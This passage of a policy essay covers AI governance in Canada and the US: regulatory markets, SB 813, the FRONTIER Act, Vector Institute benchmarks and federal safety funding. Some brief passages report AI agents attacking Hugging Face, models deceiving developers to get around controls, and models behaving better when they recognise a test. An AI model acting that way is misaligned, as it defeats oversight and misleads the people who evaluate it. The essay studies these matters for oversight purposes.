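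Ontario never had to decide whether software reviews work better than speed limits. It also gained from judging the clients as a group. A small company that drove 2 million kilometres a year, with a true crash rate exactly at the limit, would have three or more crashes in about one year out of three by chance, so the province could not fairly punish it on that evidence.

Hadfield and Clark want competition mainly to attract investment. They think checking AI systems will require new technology, including other AI systems, and that governments are bad at inventing it. A government might also find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies.

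The scheme could suit a middle-sized country. In one example, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for equal treatment of different groups, some by auditing the training data, some by testing the results and one by using panels of people. Canada licenses all seven, while Japan and the United Arab Emirates each reject the methods they distrust. A company can then sell in several countries under one regulator. Canada can use methods that firms developed for larger markets, but it would have less influence over how those methods develop.

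### Choosing and paying your own regulator

A company that can choose its regulator will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark discuss two disasters with similar origins. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to bad debt, while the law protected them from liability and no government body formally oversaw them. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work and had too little money to supervise it.

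They reply that a lenient private regulator might win clients but could also lose its government licence. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that its market share would then fall to zero. Competitors would also have a reason to report it. She does not claim that private regulators would be immune to capture, in which an industry wins over its own regulator, but she thinks it is probably no more likely than with public officials, who face lobbying and hope for industry jobs.

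This reply is fairly convincing for taxis, because crashes are easy to count and there could be dozens of companies. It is much weaker for frontier AI. If five developers shared three regulators, a regulator with two clients would lose about half its income when one left. A client can leave at any time, but a government may hesitate for years before withdrawing the regulator's licence. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies could not sustain a competitive market.

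*Both eyes open* (2023), a study of incentives in regulatory markets, suggests that even a powerful company would have trouble colluding with most of its regulators, though it does not model capture. But under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a company may need to win over only one regulator.

Governments might also shrink the market by accident. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht observes that anyone who inspects the most advanced models will see valuable secrets, so governments would probably demand expensive security. New regulators would then struggle to enter the market.

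Evaluators already depend on the companies they evaluate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the investigation used about US$400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. It also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An evaluator in this position needs the company's goodwill to do its job, though that does not mean METR's findings were wrong.

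AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they judged a risk badly. This would correct the incentive where losses are moderate. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that Bengio fears, and an insurer that expects such a catastrophe to bankrupt it has little reason to include the full cost in its premiums.

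### Outcomes nobody can count

Rare disasters are the hardest problem for the scheme. Suppose AI models under a careless regulator have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and models under a careful regulator have a 0.1 per cent chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent under the careless regulator and 99 per cent under the careful one. A government that looked only at outcomes would probably see no catastrophe under either, and so could not tell which regulator was careful.

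Hadfield and Clark propose a different arrangement for the risk of biological weapons. A government expert group would license firms that do "red teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Each firm would have to justify high confidence that the models it approves do not help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise the standard as they learned more.

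That may be the best available approach, but it gives up much of the scheme's original advantage. Hadfield argues that governments can judge results without knowing which method is right. Where there are no results to count, the expert group has to judge the methods, which takes much of the technical knowledge that governments were not supposed to need.

A measurable substitute might help. Government testers could attack a sample of approved models and record how often they succeeded, or how much each success cost, as FAR.AI did in its tests of four leading models. The private regulators would then compete against testers whose methods they could not predict. This would work for misuse, where a tester can do what a criminal would do, but less well for loss of control, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

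### From Toronto to American statehouses

The proposal reached American legislatures through Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. Fathom's version differs importantly from Hadfield and Clark's because it draws on a proposal by Dean Ball, an American policy writer, to let AI companies opt in to private oversight in return for protection from some lawsuits. Hadfield nevertheless promoted the first bill, California's SB 813, with Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman in *Private Governance*, an episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution.

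That bill stalled in 2025. Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a refined version would return the following year with changes to the legal protection. The revised bill passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 in August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. Several related measures advanced in the same year:

| Measure | Status | Must developers use a private verifier? | Legal effect |
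|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's model | Academic proposal | Yes | Penalties for companies without a licensed regulator |
| California SB 813, early version | Stalled in 2025 | No | Protection from some lawsuits |
| California SB 813, final version | Law | No | Courts may consider an audit, but it does not settle the case |
| Connecticut pilot, up to five verifiers | Law | No | Certification helps a company in court |
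| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Law | Yes, an annual audit for major frontier developers | A legal duty |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Yes, for the largest developers | Fines of up to US$1 million per violation per day |

In April 2026, Virginia passed a more cautious law that requires a state commission to study the idea. Fathom (2026) called it the first state law to advance the framework. A bill before the Minnesota Legislature would license verifiers.

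The final text of SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces, keeps the parts of the scheme that concern the verifiers. By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending or removing them. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. A verifier could still favour a client in the hope of repeat business.

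SB 813 leaves out any requirement that companies hire a verifier, and the state sets no outcome such as a maximum level of risk. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered people from conducting certain audits from 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both measures, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared a separate Californian regime. OpenAI's support is weak evidence that the laws are good, since taking part in SB 813's scheme is voluntary.

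The FRONTIER Act would come closer to Hadfield and Clark's design. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a federal official would license the verifiers, and developers with revenues above US$5 billion that spend at least US$10 billion on AI development would have to hire one. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could restrict the model. The bill would also require annual reports on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

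The bill's target shows how hard it is to define an outcome for catastrophic risk. Verifiers would assess whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, and the government would have trouble proving either wrong. The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own rules on the same subjects, including the audits that Illinois has made compulsory.

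### Registering models and agents

Hadfield has also proposed a much simpler law that would only require companies to tell the government what they have built. She made the case in July 2023 with the publisher Tim O'Reilly and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who now sits on LawZero's board. At the time, they suggested covering models just larger than GPT-4 because governments knew least about the newest models, not because danger begins at that size.

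As Hadfield describes it, a developer that wanted to offer such a model in a country would first disclose its size, the amount and sources of its training data, the tests the developer had run and the risks it knew of. The government would keep the information confidential, and the developer would not have to pass any test. Officials could compare disclosures from all the leading companies, which no outsider can do now, and would gain expertise by doing so.

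Customers would do part of the enforcement. A business would have to check that a model is registered before buying access to it, just as an employer must check that a new worker has the right to work. If one developer reported an alarming ability, the government could suspend similar models' registrations, and legitimate customers would have to stop using them.

This works best for models that companies sell as an online service. Hadfield thought in her 2026 article that downloadable models were still too small to matter, but they have since improved greatly, and a criminal who has downloaded one will not check a register. Because the proposal applies when a developer wants to deploy a model, it might also miss a company that uses a dangerous system only for its own research. The FRONTIER Act would address part of that gap by making large developers register and report catastrophic risks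 from models they use internally, as well as incidents such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The congressional summary mentions no duty for customers to check the register.

Hadfield wants a separate register for AI agents. Someone who makes a contract with an agent, or suffers a loss because of one, needs to know whom to sue. Corporations deal with a similar problem by registering an address where a court can deliver papers. Agents might need the same, and she thinks the law may eventually let them own property and be sued in their own names. But an agent with its own assets could shield the person behind it from liability, so she suggests that such agents would have to hold assets or insurance to meet claims.

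### What the public fears

In regulatory markets, governments decide which outcomes matter, so it helps to know what people want. In October and November 2023, the institute and another University of Toronto group, the Policy, Elections and Representation Lab, surveyed 23,882 people in 21 countries. They published the results in 2024 as *Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence*.

Respondents worried most about people using AI for harmful purposes and about its effect on jobs, each named by 49 per cent. Privacy concerned 45 per cent, but only 26 per cent were concerned about unequal access to the technology and 24 per cent about bias and discrimination, a central subject of the responsible AI tradition. About 63 per cent had heard of ChatGPT, with national figures ranging from 43 per cent in Poland to 82 per cent in India.

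The figure for India is surprisingly high for a country where many people were not online in 2023, so the sample there probably included too many urban and educated people. Comparisons between countries are therefore less reliable than the overall ranking of concerns. A low figure for bias might only mean that respondents thought other problems were more urgent. The survey predates the wide use of agents and the incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed considerably.

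### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, Canada's attempt at a general AI law, in June 2022, while Hadfield was director. It was part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law for businesses. The act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased results. A commissioner inside the industry ministry would have helped enforce it, and the worst offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue.

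The bill left it to later regulations to define "high-impact". Critics objected that the government was asking Parliament to approve a law without knowing whom it covered. They also objected to giving enforcement to the ministry that promotes the AI industry. In November 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, offered amendments that listed types of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose models. MPs on the House industry committee spent much of their time on the privacy provisions, which came first in the bill. They had not finished when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, which ended the bill.

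The institute took part in the debate. A witness from CIFAR told the committee that Hadfield had appeared before it a week or two earlier, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The witness also described a CIFAR policy brief, *Regulatory Transformation in the Age of AI*, which drew on the ideas of Hadfield and her colleagues and called for more innovative ways of regulating a fast-moving technology. The brief argued that AI would disrupt existing regulation in areas such as medicine and finance and create new harms.

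The act contained little that resembled regulatory markets. It would have let the minister order a company suspected of breaking the rules to undergo an audit, and the company could have hired an independent auditor to do it, but there were no licensed regulators competing for clients. Regulatory markets would probably not have satisfied the bill's critics either, since they would have left even more of the detail until after the vote. But they would at least have required Parliament to debate the outcomes it wanted.

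Hadfield continued to argue for regulatory markets in Canada after the bill died. Her article *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future* (Hadfield, 2025), published in the Ottawa newspaper The Hill Times in July 2025, promoted an institute report on the idea. The report grew out of a workshop she led in Toronto in April 2024 with people from government, technology companies and civil society. The federal government has since made plans for certification, but Canadian law does not appear to require AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The institute's clearest influence in Ottawa now comes through the federal advisory posts that Lie and Sheila McIlraith hold.

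### After Hadfield

When Hadfield moved to Johns Hopkins University in the United States in 2024, the Schwartz Reisman Institute lost the person most closely associated with its legal ideas. She still lists the Vector Institute as an affiliation. Computer scientists such as Lie and Roger Grosse now hold the Schwartz Reisman Institute's most prominent posts, and the institute described David Duvenaud as "SRI Chair" on social media in November 2025. It maintains its interest in law through opinion pieces and summer jobs for law students, but it has not produced a comparably well-known proposal since.

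Hadfield's departure probably made little difference to Canadian legislation, which had taken up little of her idea of regulatory markets while she was in Toronto. But her departure did move the development of that idea elsewhere. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a workshop on private verifiers that she opened in Paris in February 2026. California will write its criteria for verifiers by 2028, and if Canada then wants to license such firms, they may already have built their methods around American rules.

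## The Vector Institute's trust and safety programs

The Vector Institute in Toronto employs some engineers who know how to test AI systems, a skill Canada would need if it ever licensed firms to check them. Vector is better known for affiliated professors such as David Duvenaud, Roger Grosse and Nicolas Papernot, but its own staff mostly help hospitals, banks and start-ups use AI, and their trust and safety programs grew out of that work.

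### Tools, training and borrowed staff

Vector's AI Engineering team turns research into software that other organizations can use. The Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* describes a model, built with Toronto hospital researchers and a diabetes charity, that predicts which people with diabetes face serious foot complications after leaving hospital. The model shows clinicians the factors behind each prediction. Another tool, CyclOps, detects when the data reaching a hospital's model no longer resemble the data the model was trained on. This can happen, for instance, when a laboratory buys a machine whose readings run slightly higher.

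More than 30 companies sponsor Vector, including the large Canadian banks, Google and NVIDIA. In the year to March 2026, Vector trained 5,343 people from industry and ran 17 joint projects with sponsors. Sponsors can also test models in a separate environment, according to the Vector Institute (2025). The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists a National Research Council program in which Vector hires and supervises staff and lends about two to each company.

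Vector's clearest example of safety work with a company is its project with MedMe Health, a start-up that was building an AI voice agent to answer and make phone calls for pharmacies. Vector helped MedMe design tests of whether the agent would give medical advice, mishandle private information or fail to understand some accents, so that the company could fix these problems before launch.

### Six principles

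In June 2023 the Vector Institute (2023) published six trust and safety principles, adapted from those of the OECD:

1. AI should benefit people and the planet.
2. AI systems should reflect democratic values, including human rights and the rule of law.
3. They should respect people's privacy and security.
4. They should remain robust, secure and safe for as long as anyone uses them.
5. People should be able to understand and challenge the results.
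6. Organizations should answer for the systems they deploy, and governments need to legislate.

Vector's six principles are much shorter than the Montreal Declaration and cover similar ground. The first includes a firm commitment not to develop lethal autonomous weapons or manipulative methods of keeping users engaged. In the last, Vector accepts that companies need laws as well as good intentions, which is a little unusual for an institute that depends on corporate sponsors. The introduction mentions the "existential risks" of AI, but none of the principles deals with losing control of an AI system.

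The principles bind Vector only loosely. Its code of conduct requires its research and products to comply with the law or, where there is no law, with industry best practices "such as" the principles. Other organizations can use the principles as a starting point for their own policies.

### Applying a principle at a bank

Vector explains how to put the principles into practice in a playbook for product teams, the Vector Institute's *Principles in Action*. Suppose a sponsor bank wants a model to block fraudulent card payments and is applying the fourth principle, on robustness and safety. The playbook's steps would lead it to do roughly the following:

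1. **Compare the costs of errors.** A false alarm strands a customer at a checkout, while a missed fraud costs money.
2. **Run a silent trial.** The model judges real payments, but the fraud staff can't see its verdicts, so it can't influence their decisions.
3. **Attack it.** A security team tries to trick or misuse the model.
4. **Compare groups of customers.** The bank checks whether the model works as well for some as for others.
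5. **Launch in stages.** A small group of volunteers uses it first, and the bank decides in advance how far performance may drop before it acts.

The fourth step can uncover problems that don't show up in an average. For example, the silent trial might cover 100,000 legitimate payments, of which the model would have blocked 1,000, or 1 per cent. If recent immigrants made 5,000 of the payments and the model would have blocked 200 of those, their rate would be 4 per cent, nearly five times everyone else's. The bank would then have to decide whether that is acceptable, because Vector leaves the standard to the company and its customers.

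The real sponsor cases that Vector publicizes are less specific. In the Vector Institute's *Responsible AI in Action* (2025), Canadian Tire's head of AI credits Vector with training staff, contributing to the retailer's AI conference and educating its board. This help may well have improved the company's decisions, but the account doesn't mention a product that Canadian Tire changed or cancelled because of a principle.

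In its playbook, Vector advises teams to avoid AI when customers need to know exactly why something happened, when the harm from errors would outweigh a small improvement, or when the priority is to launch quickly. A bank that followed this advice literally would not use AI for many loan decisions.

The advice on measuring success is weaker. Vector suggests inferring users' happiness from how long they stay on a site and whether they return the next day. These are bad measures for a companion chatbot, since a lonely teenager might stay longest in the conversations that do the most harm. A company that optimized for them could end up with the manipulative engagement that Vector's first principle rejects.

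### Eleven models and sixteen benchmarks

Vector's most substantial contribution to AI safety so far is probably its testing. For its *State of Evaluation Study*, released on 10 April 2025, Vector's engineers ran 11 models through 16 benchmarks, or standard tests. Six of the models were closed, meaning only the companies that made them could run them: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other five, from Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Cohere, were open. Hemmadi (2025), in *This new test shows the pros and cons of major AI models*, reported that five engineers had started on the project the previous summer.

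Most of the benchmarks consist of separate questions on subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Others give agents multi-step tasks that require tools. Vector ran these with a simple general-purpose program that lets a model reason, act, look at the result and continue. The agent benchmarks included AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests, and hacking puzzles that Google DeepMind had designed to detect dangerous capabilities. Vector helped DeepMind make the puzzles public and checked them independently.

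The following scores are from a results file in jwilles's *Test* on Hugging Face. The file contains agent results for only five models, and one of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, is not among the 11 in Vector's article.

| Model | Hard science questions (GPQA) | Assistant tasks (GAIA) | Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | AgentHarm, harmful tasks | AgentHarm, harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
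| o1 | 75.5% | 41.1% | 0.4% | 8.8% | 72.4% |
| o3-mini | 73.7% | 27.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 54.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0% | 33.8% | 6.7% | 14.8% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.8% | 13.8% | 0.4% | 29.0% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o | 51.0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 50.0% | 82.5% |

As with Mila's SafeArena, a low score on the harmful tasks may reflect refusal or lack of skill, and the harmless tasks help distinguish the two. Dividing each model's harmful score by its harmless score gives about 12 per cent for o1, 18 for Claude, 23 for o3-mini, 49 for Gemini and 61 for GPT-4o. By this rough measure, Claude was safer than o3-mini, although o3-mini had the lower harmful score. Vector attributed the good results of o1 and Claude to more frequent refusals.

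DeepSeek-R1 scored highest among open models on the science questions, with 70.5 per cent, ahead of Claude and not far behind o1. Cohere's Command R+ came last with 31.9 per cent; guessing would earn about 25 per cent. Cohere and Google both sponsor Vector, and neither had a flattering result, which is some evidence that sponsorship did not influence the scores.

Several gaps between models are less reliable than they look. The scores on one set of hacking puzzles are all multiples of 1/13, so there were apparently only 13 puzzles, and solving one more would raise a model's score by almost 8 percentage points. Claude solved eight and o1 solved six, which is too small a difference for a buyer to choose between them.

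### Why Vector published the code

John Willes, the engineering manager who led the project, told Hemmadi that three evaluators could run the same benchmarks and get three different results. All five models did terribly on software repair, for example, and Vector concluded that such work needs an agent program built for the job. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that performance on the same benchmark rose significantly in February 2026, when the research group improved the agent program and the test environment and allowed models to write more. A low score can therefore mean that the tester gave the model poor tools, so it is risky to treat one as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

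Companies also have reason to present their own scores favourably. In April 2025 Meta promoted the ranking of a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released. Deval Pandya, then Vector's vice-president of AI engineering, said that large companies had built their own testing systems but mostly kept them private. Vector wanted to help smaller firms and policymakers who had nothing comparable.

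Vector therefore published its code, the questions and the models' responses rather than only a ranking, so others can look for mistakes. There are some. In the results file, the log linked to one of DeepSeek-R1's scores is dated October 2024, although DeepSeek released the model in January 2025. The log's name matches the one for Command R+ on the same test, so somebody probably copied the wrong link.

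### What has replaced the scores

The leading models in December 2026 are all newer than the study, so it is no guide to them. Some of its benchmarks were already saturated when it appeared, meaning that the best models scored so highly that the tests barely distinguished between them. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) listed three of the tests Vector used, MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, as saturated. On HumanEval, a programming test, Vector recorded scores of 98 per cent for o3-mini, 97 for o1 and 96 for DeepSeek-R1.

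Newer tests use longer and more realistic tasks. Scale Labs runs several public rankings, including one in which agents write tests for professional software. Claude Fable 5.1 leads it with 67 per cent. In another, on using real software tools, the top three models score between 86 and 88 per cent, a spread within the margins of error. That ranking may also soon stop separating the best models.

Vector does not appear to have produced a second edition of its study. Pandya told Hemmadi that Vector could not keep testing every new model and hoped other research organizations would take on some of the work. Victor Zhong, a Vector faculty member who built a benchmark for agents that operate computers, wants tests that change as models improve, but he acknowledges that these take money and effort to maintain. CIFAR's *Building safer AI with advanced evaluation methods* (December 2025) reported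 that Zhong and Wenhu Chen, both Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, were developing new safety benchmarks.

### Inspect Evals

Vector's testing code has probably been more useful than its scores. According to the Vector Institute's *Evaluation Leaderboard*, Vector built Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks, with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit. The benchmarks run on Inspect, a free program for testing models that the British institute launched in 2024.

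Researchers used to rewrite a benchmark's code for each project, and small differences could change the results. One team might accept "42.0" when the expected answer was "42", while another marked it wrong. Inspect Evals packages each benchmark's questions with the method for presenting them to a model and the marking rules. A tester chooses a model, runs the package and gets a log of every question and response.

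Other testers have adopted the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals*. Epoch AI based its versions of two benchmarks, one in science and one in mathematics, on Inspect Evals "with light modifications" and wrote its own code for others. The current list includes tests in which agents reproduce the results of a research paper or carry out real engineering tasks. At least one test is marked as unfinished.

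A shared collection makes tests easier to repeat, but if its marking rules contain a mistake, every laboratory that uses the package will get the same wrong score, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Two scores from the same package aren't always comparable, because testers can still choose different agent programs and limits. The questions are also public, so a developer may train a model on them, a problem that also undermines audits based on public data.

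### Two tools for bias

HumaniBench, which Vector's engineers also built, tests models that work with both images and text for fairness, empathy, inclusion and ethical reasoning. The team found biases in nearly all the leading models, mostly related to age, race and language. Vector's annual report gives no figures for this result, so it doesn't show how serious the biases were or which models were most biased.

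The test's subject also limits what it can establish, because a model can describe a photograph of an elderly woman respectfully and still read her X-ray less accurately than other patients'. Someone has to decide what counts as an empathetic answer, and people from different cultures may disagree. HumaniBench can show that a model has a problem, but a good score doesn't show that a particular product is fair.

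UnBIAS, another Vector tool, looks for biased wording in text and suggests a more neutral version. It could help an employer remove "young and energetic" from a job advertisement, but changing the wording does not change the decision behind it. If a bank's model refuses too many applicants from poor districts, using UnBIAS on the refusal letters would not lead to more approved loans. Such a tool may also remove wording that matters, such as a witness's description of a racist insult, so its users need to know how often it changes text it should have left alone.

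Vector's most precise performance figures tend to come from its business clients. PAVE, a company that reads odometers and vehicle numbers from photographs, reported that work with Vector had improved its accuracy by 98 per cent. Taken literally, this means the earlier system was right about half the time at best, since accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. PAVE may have meant that accuracy reached 98 per cent, which would probably be a smaller improvement.

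### Who pays and who leads

The Vector Institute's *2024-25 Financials* show where its money came from in the year to March 2025:

| Source | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government of Canada | C$14.1 million | 38% |
| Companies | C$9.1 million | 25% |
| Government of Ontario | C$8.1 million | 22% |
| Investments and other income | C$5.5 million | 15% |

The federal share includes C$5 million earmarked for commercialization. Vector spent C$42.7 million, C$5.9 million more than it received, mostly because of a new computing program. It still had C$48.4 million in net assets. Vector spent C$5.6 million on AI engineering, about 13 per cent of its spending. The accounts have no separate line for safety.

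The Vector Institute's leaders come mainly from business. Ed Clark, who chairs the board, used to run TD Bank, a founding sponsor. Glenda Crisp, the president since April 2025 (Vector Institute, 2025), headed data and analytics at Thomson Reuters, another founding sponsor, and had worked at National Australia Bank. Pascal Poupart, a professor at the University of Waterloo, became interim research director in January 2026. Pandya has left to start a company, and Kathryn Hume took over AI engineering in May 2026.

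### Does trust lead to adoption?

Vector's leaders say they want more companies to use AI. When Tony Gaffney stepped down as president in March 2025, he said in the Vector Institute's *CEO Update* (2025) that hesitation threatened Canada's lead and that businesses should "move forward decisively". Crisp says the institute's defining challenge is to close the gap between small and large businesses ethically and equitably. The Vector Institute's *Ontario’s AI Ecosystem Snapshot 2025/2026* (2026) highlights new companies, jobs and adoption. Vector doesn't report comparable counts of harms prevented or of products that clients abandoned after testing.

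The institute replies that responsible AI is good business, because companies and the public won't use systems they don't trust. This is true of many ordinary products. A pharmacy whose voice agent gave dangerous advice would lose customers, so MedMe had both a commercial and an ethical reason to test its agent. Safety staff who know a business well can also get changes made that an outside critic could not.

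People can trust an unsafe system, so rising adoption doesn't show that their trust is justified. The argument also works only for harms that customers notice and blame on the seller. A customer might leave a bank that wrongly blocked her card, but she is unlikely to leave because the model behind its chatbot could help a stranger attack a power grid. Vector's clients have little commercial reason to pay for work on such risks, and most do not build frontier models.

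Public money could fill the gap, but the federal government also judges the institutes' work with companies largely by business results. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada reports that 75 per cent of the companies the three national institutes have helped since 2021 became more productive or saved money. Making frontier risk a priority would change Vector's role, and neither its mission nor its funders require that.

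Vector's recent plans give little sign of such a change. In its 2025-26 annual report, the passage on building safer AI concerns the public good, rights and Canadian values. It lists nine people from Vector's community who joined the research program that CIFAR runs for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but does not discuss catastrophic risk. Vector also celebrates an "AI scientist" from the group of Jeff Clune, a faculty member at the University of British Columbia. The system comes up with research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the paper. Yoshua Bengio worries most about untrusted AI doing this kind of work on the next generation of AI, but Vector mentions only the time it could save.

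## How federal money reaches safety research

The federal government is Vector's largest funder, but it seldom pays safety researchers directly. Parliament approves a budget, and the industry ministry signs an agreement with an organization such as CIFAR, which passes the money to an institute or a professor. Most of the money Ottawa has committed since 2017 is for AI in general. The government first set aside funds for a safety institute in 2024.

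### The 2017 strategy and its renewal

The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy began with C$125 million for 2017 to 2022, mainly to attract and train researchers. Budget 2021 renewed it with C$443.8 million for the years to 2031. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) shows where nearly all of the second sum went:

- **CIFAR, C$208 million over ten years:** the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, and research and training at Mila, Vector and Amii.
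- **Global Innovation Clusters, C$125 million:** five industry groups that help businesses adopt Canadian AI.
- **The three national institutes, C$60 million:** help for companies that want to develop or use AI.
- **Digital Research Alliance of Canada, C$40 million:** computing for AI researchers.
- **Standards Council of Canada, C$8.6 million:** technical standards for AI.

In late 2024 the government added C$150 million for the clusters and C$24 million for the institutes' commercial work, which brought the total since 2017 to about C$742 million.

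An institute gets money from the strategy by two routes. CIFAR supports its research and training, and the ministry pays separately for its work with businesses. Both routes use contribution agreements, which are contracts that require the recipient to spend the money on agreed activities. Neither route had a budget line for safety, but professors could choose to use the money for safety research, and several did.

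The ministry's evaluators reported that 84 per cent of the chairs who answered their survey thought the strategy extremely important, as one would expect from people whose research it funds. The complaints are more informative. Interviewees described poor coordination among the many federal AI programs, and small businesses wanted more training and help than the institutes could supply.

### What a chair pays for

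A Canada CIFAR AI Chair is a research grant held by an individual researcher. David Duvenaud's was worth C$750,000 in 2021 and came up for renewal in 2026, so it provided about C$150,000 a year. That might support three doctoral students, with some money left for travel and computing. The university normally still pays the professor's salary.

If all 130 current chairs were worth as much as his, they would cost C$19.5 million a year. CIFAR's C$208 million averages C$20.8 million a year, which would leave C$1.3 million a year for the research centres and training at the institutes that it also has to cover. Either the average chair is smaller or CIFAR has other money.

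Chair holders choose what to study. Among them, Sheila McIlraith, Zhijing Jin and David Krueger work on safety, while others work on cancer detection or fact-checking. This freedom gives them much the same protection from ministers as a research council grant, but it means the only way to work out how much chair money goes to safety is to check each holder's research.

Officials often point out that the chairs rank third in the world for research impact per person, behind Google and a Max Planck institute in Germany. But CIFAR picks people who are already successful, so the ranking doesn't show how much the grants contributed.

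### Computers that arrived late

The Digital Research Alliance was supposed to use the C$40 million for computing to buy three AI computing systems, with priority for the chairs and other AI researchers. It planned to choose the systems by the spring of 2023 but did so about 21 months late. Other steps ran one to two years behind, and some were not due to finish until early 2025, nearly four years after the budget that funded the systems.

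The evaluators blamed the delay on procurement rules, the number of organizations involved, an equipment shortage and a long negotiation over how to divide processor time. The institutes wanted quick access, while the Alliance and the ministry wanted a process that was fair to the whole country. Large language models had also raised demand for computing so much that the people interviewed already saw the new machines as a stopgap. Such delays do more damage in AI than in most sciences, since a study of 2021's models was of limited use by 2025.

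### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

Budget 2024 provided about C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing and C$50 million over five years for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which the government launched that November. The rest was for start-ups, small businesses and workers whose jobs AI affects.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) has an office in the industry ministry that handles policy and international relations, while CIFAR and the National Research Council run its research. Its official web page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, gives no staff numbers.

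Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, put the budget of CIFAR's program at C$27 million. That leaves C$23 million of the original C$50 million for everything else, including the National Research Council's projects. By December 2025 the council had begun 13 projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection, robot safety and the risks of autonomous agents.

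Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, direct the CIFAR program. They told Lowey that it would start with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival. CIFAR set up a research council to guide the program, with members from the National Research Council and the three institutes.

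McIlraith sits on that council and also holds one of the program's grants. Hadfield, Bengio and Jin have grants too, and all three have worked closely with people who advise the government. These overlaps are hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists, and the projects look sensible. Still, the overlaps make it important that council members stay out of decisions about their own and their close colleagues' proposals.

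### Two grants of C$100,000

CIFAR announced its first ten AI safety Catalyst Grants on 4 June 2025, about 14 months after the budget (Brooks 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Each provided C$100,000 for a year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers, though two full salaries would exceed the grant.

One grant went to Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a University of Toronto chemist who works on self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. He wanted to borrow three safety measures from aviation and engineering. A recorder like an aircraft's black box would keep a log for investigators. Several AI agents would monitor the work. A "digital twin", a simulation of the laboratory, would track its conditions, so that work could stop if, for example, a flask grew hotter than the simulation predicted.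 These measures are useful whether an accident is caused by a misaligned agent, a bad instruction or a broken valve.

Another grant went to Yoshua Bengio to develop a guardrail for AI agents. The project was to use generative flow networks to find the hidden reasons behind what people say and check how accurate those reasons are. It is recognizably part of the Scientist AI research, and CIFAR announced the grant the day after Bengio launched LawZero.

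The topics of the other eight included foreign disinformation, privacy in image generators and the safety of AI-written software. Gillian Hadfield, by then at Johns Hopkins, received one to study whether debate could improve the moral and legal reasoning of AI agents. McIlraith's was for turning written guidance, such as a staff training manual, into formal rules that an agent must follow and a person can read.

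### Larger and later awards

In November 2025 CIFAR started two Solution Networks, which are longer-running research teams. Each receives C$700,000, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. One, led by Ebrahim Bagheri and Maura Grossman, deals with AI-generated material in the courts, where a judge may have to decide whether a recording is genuine. The other, led by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and Blessing Ogbuokiri, tries to reduce AI systems' bias against speakers of minority dialects.

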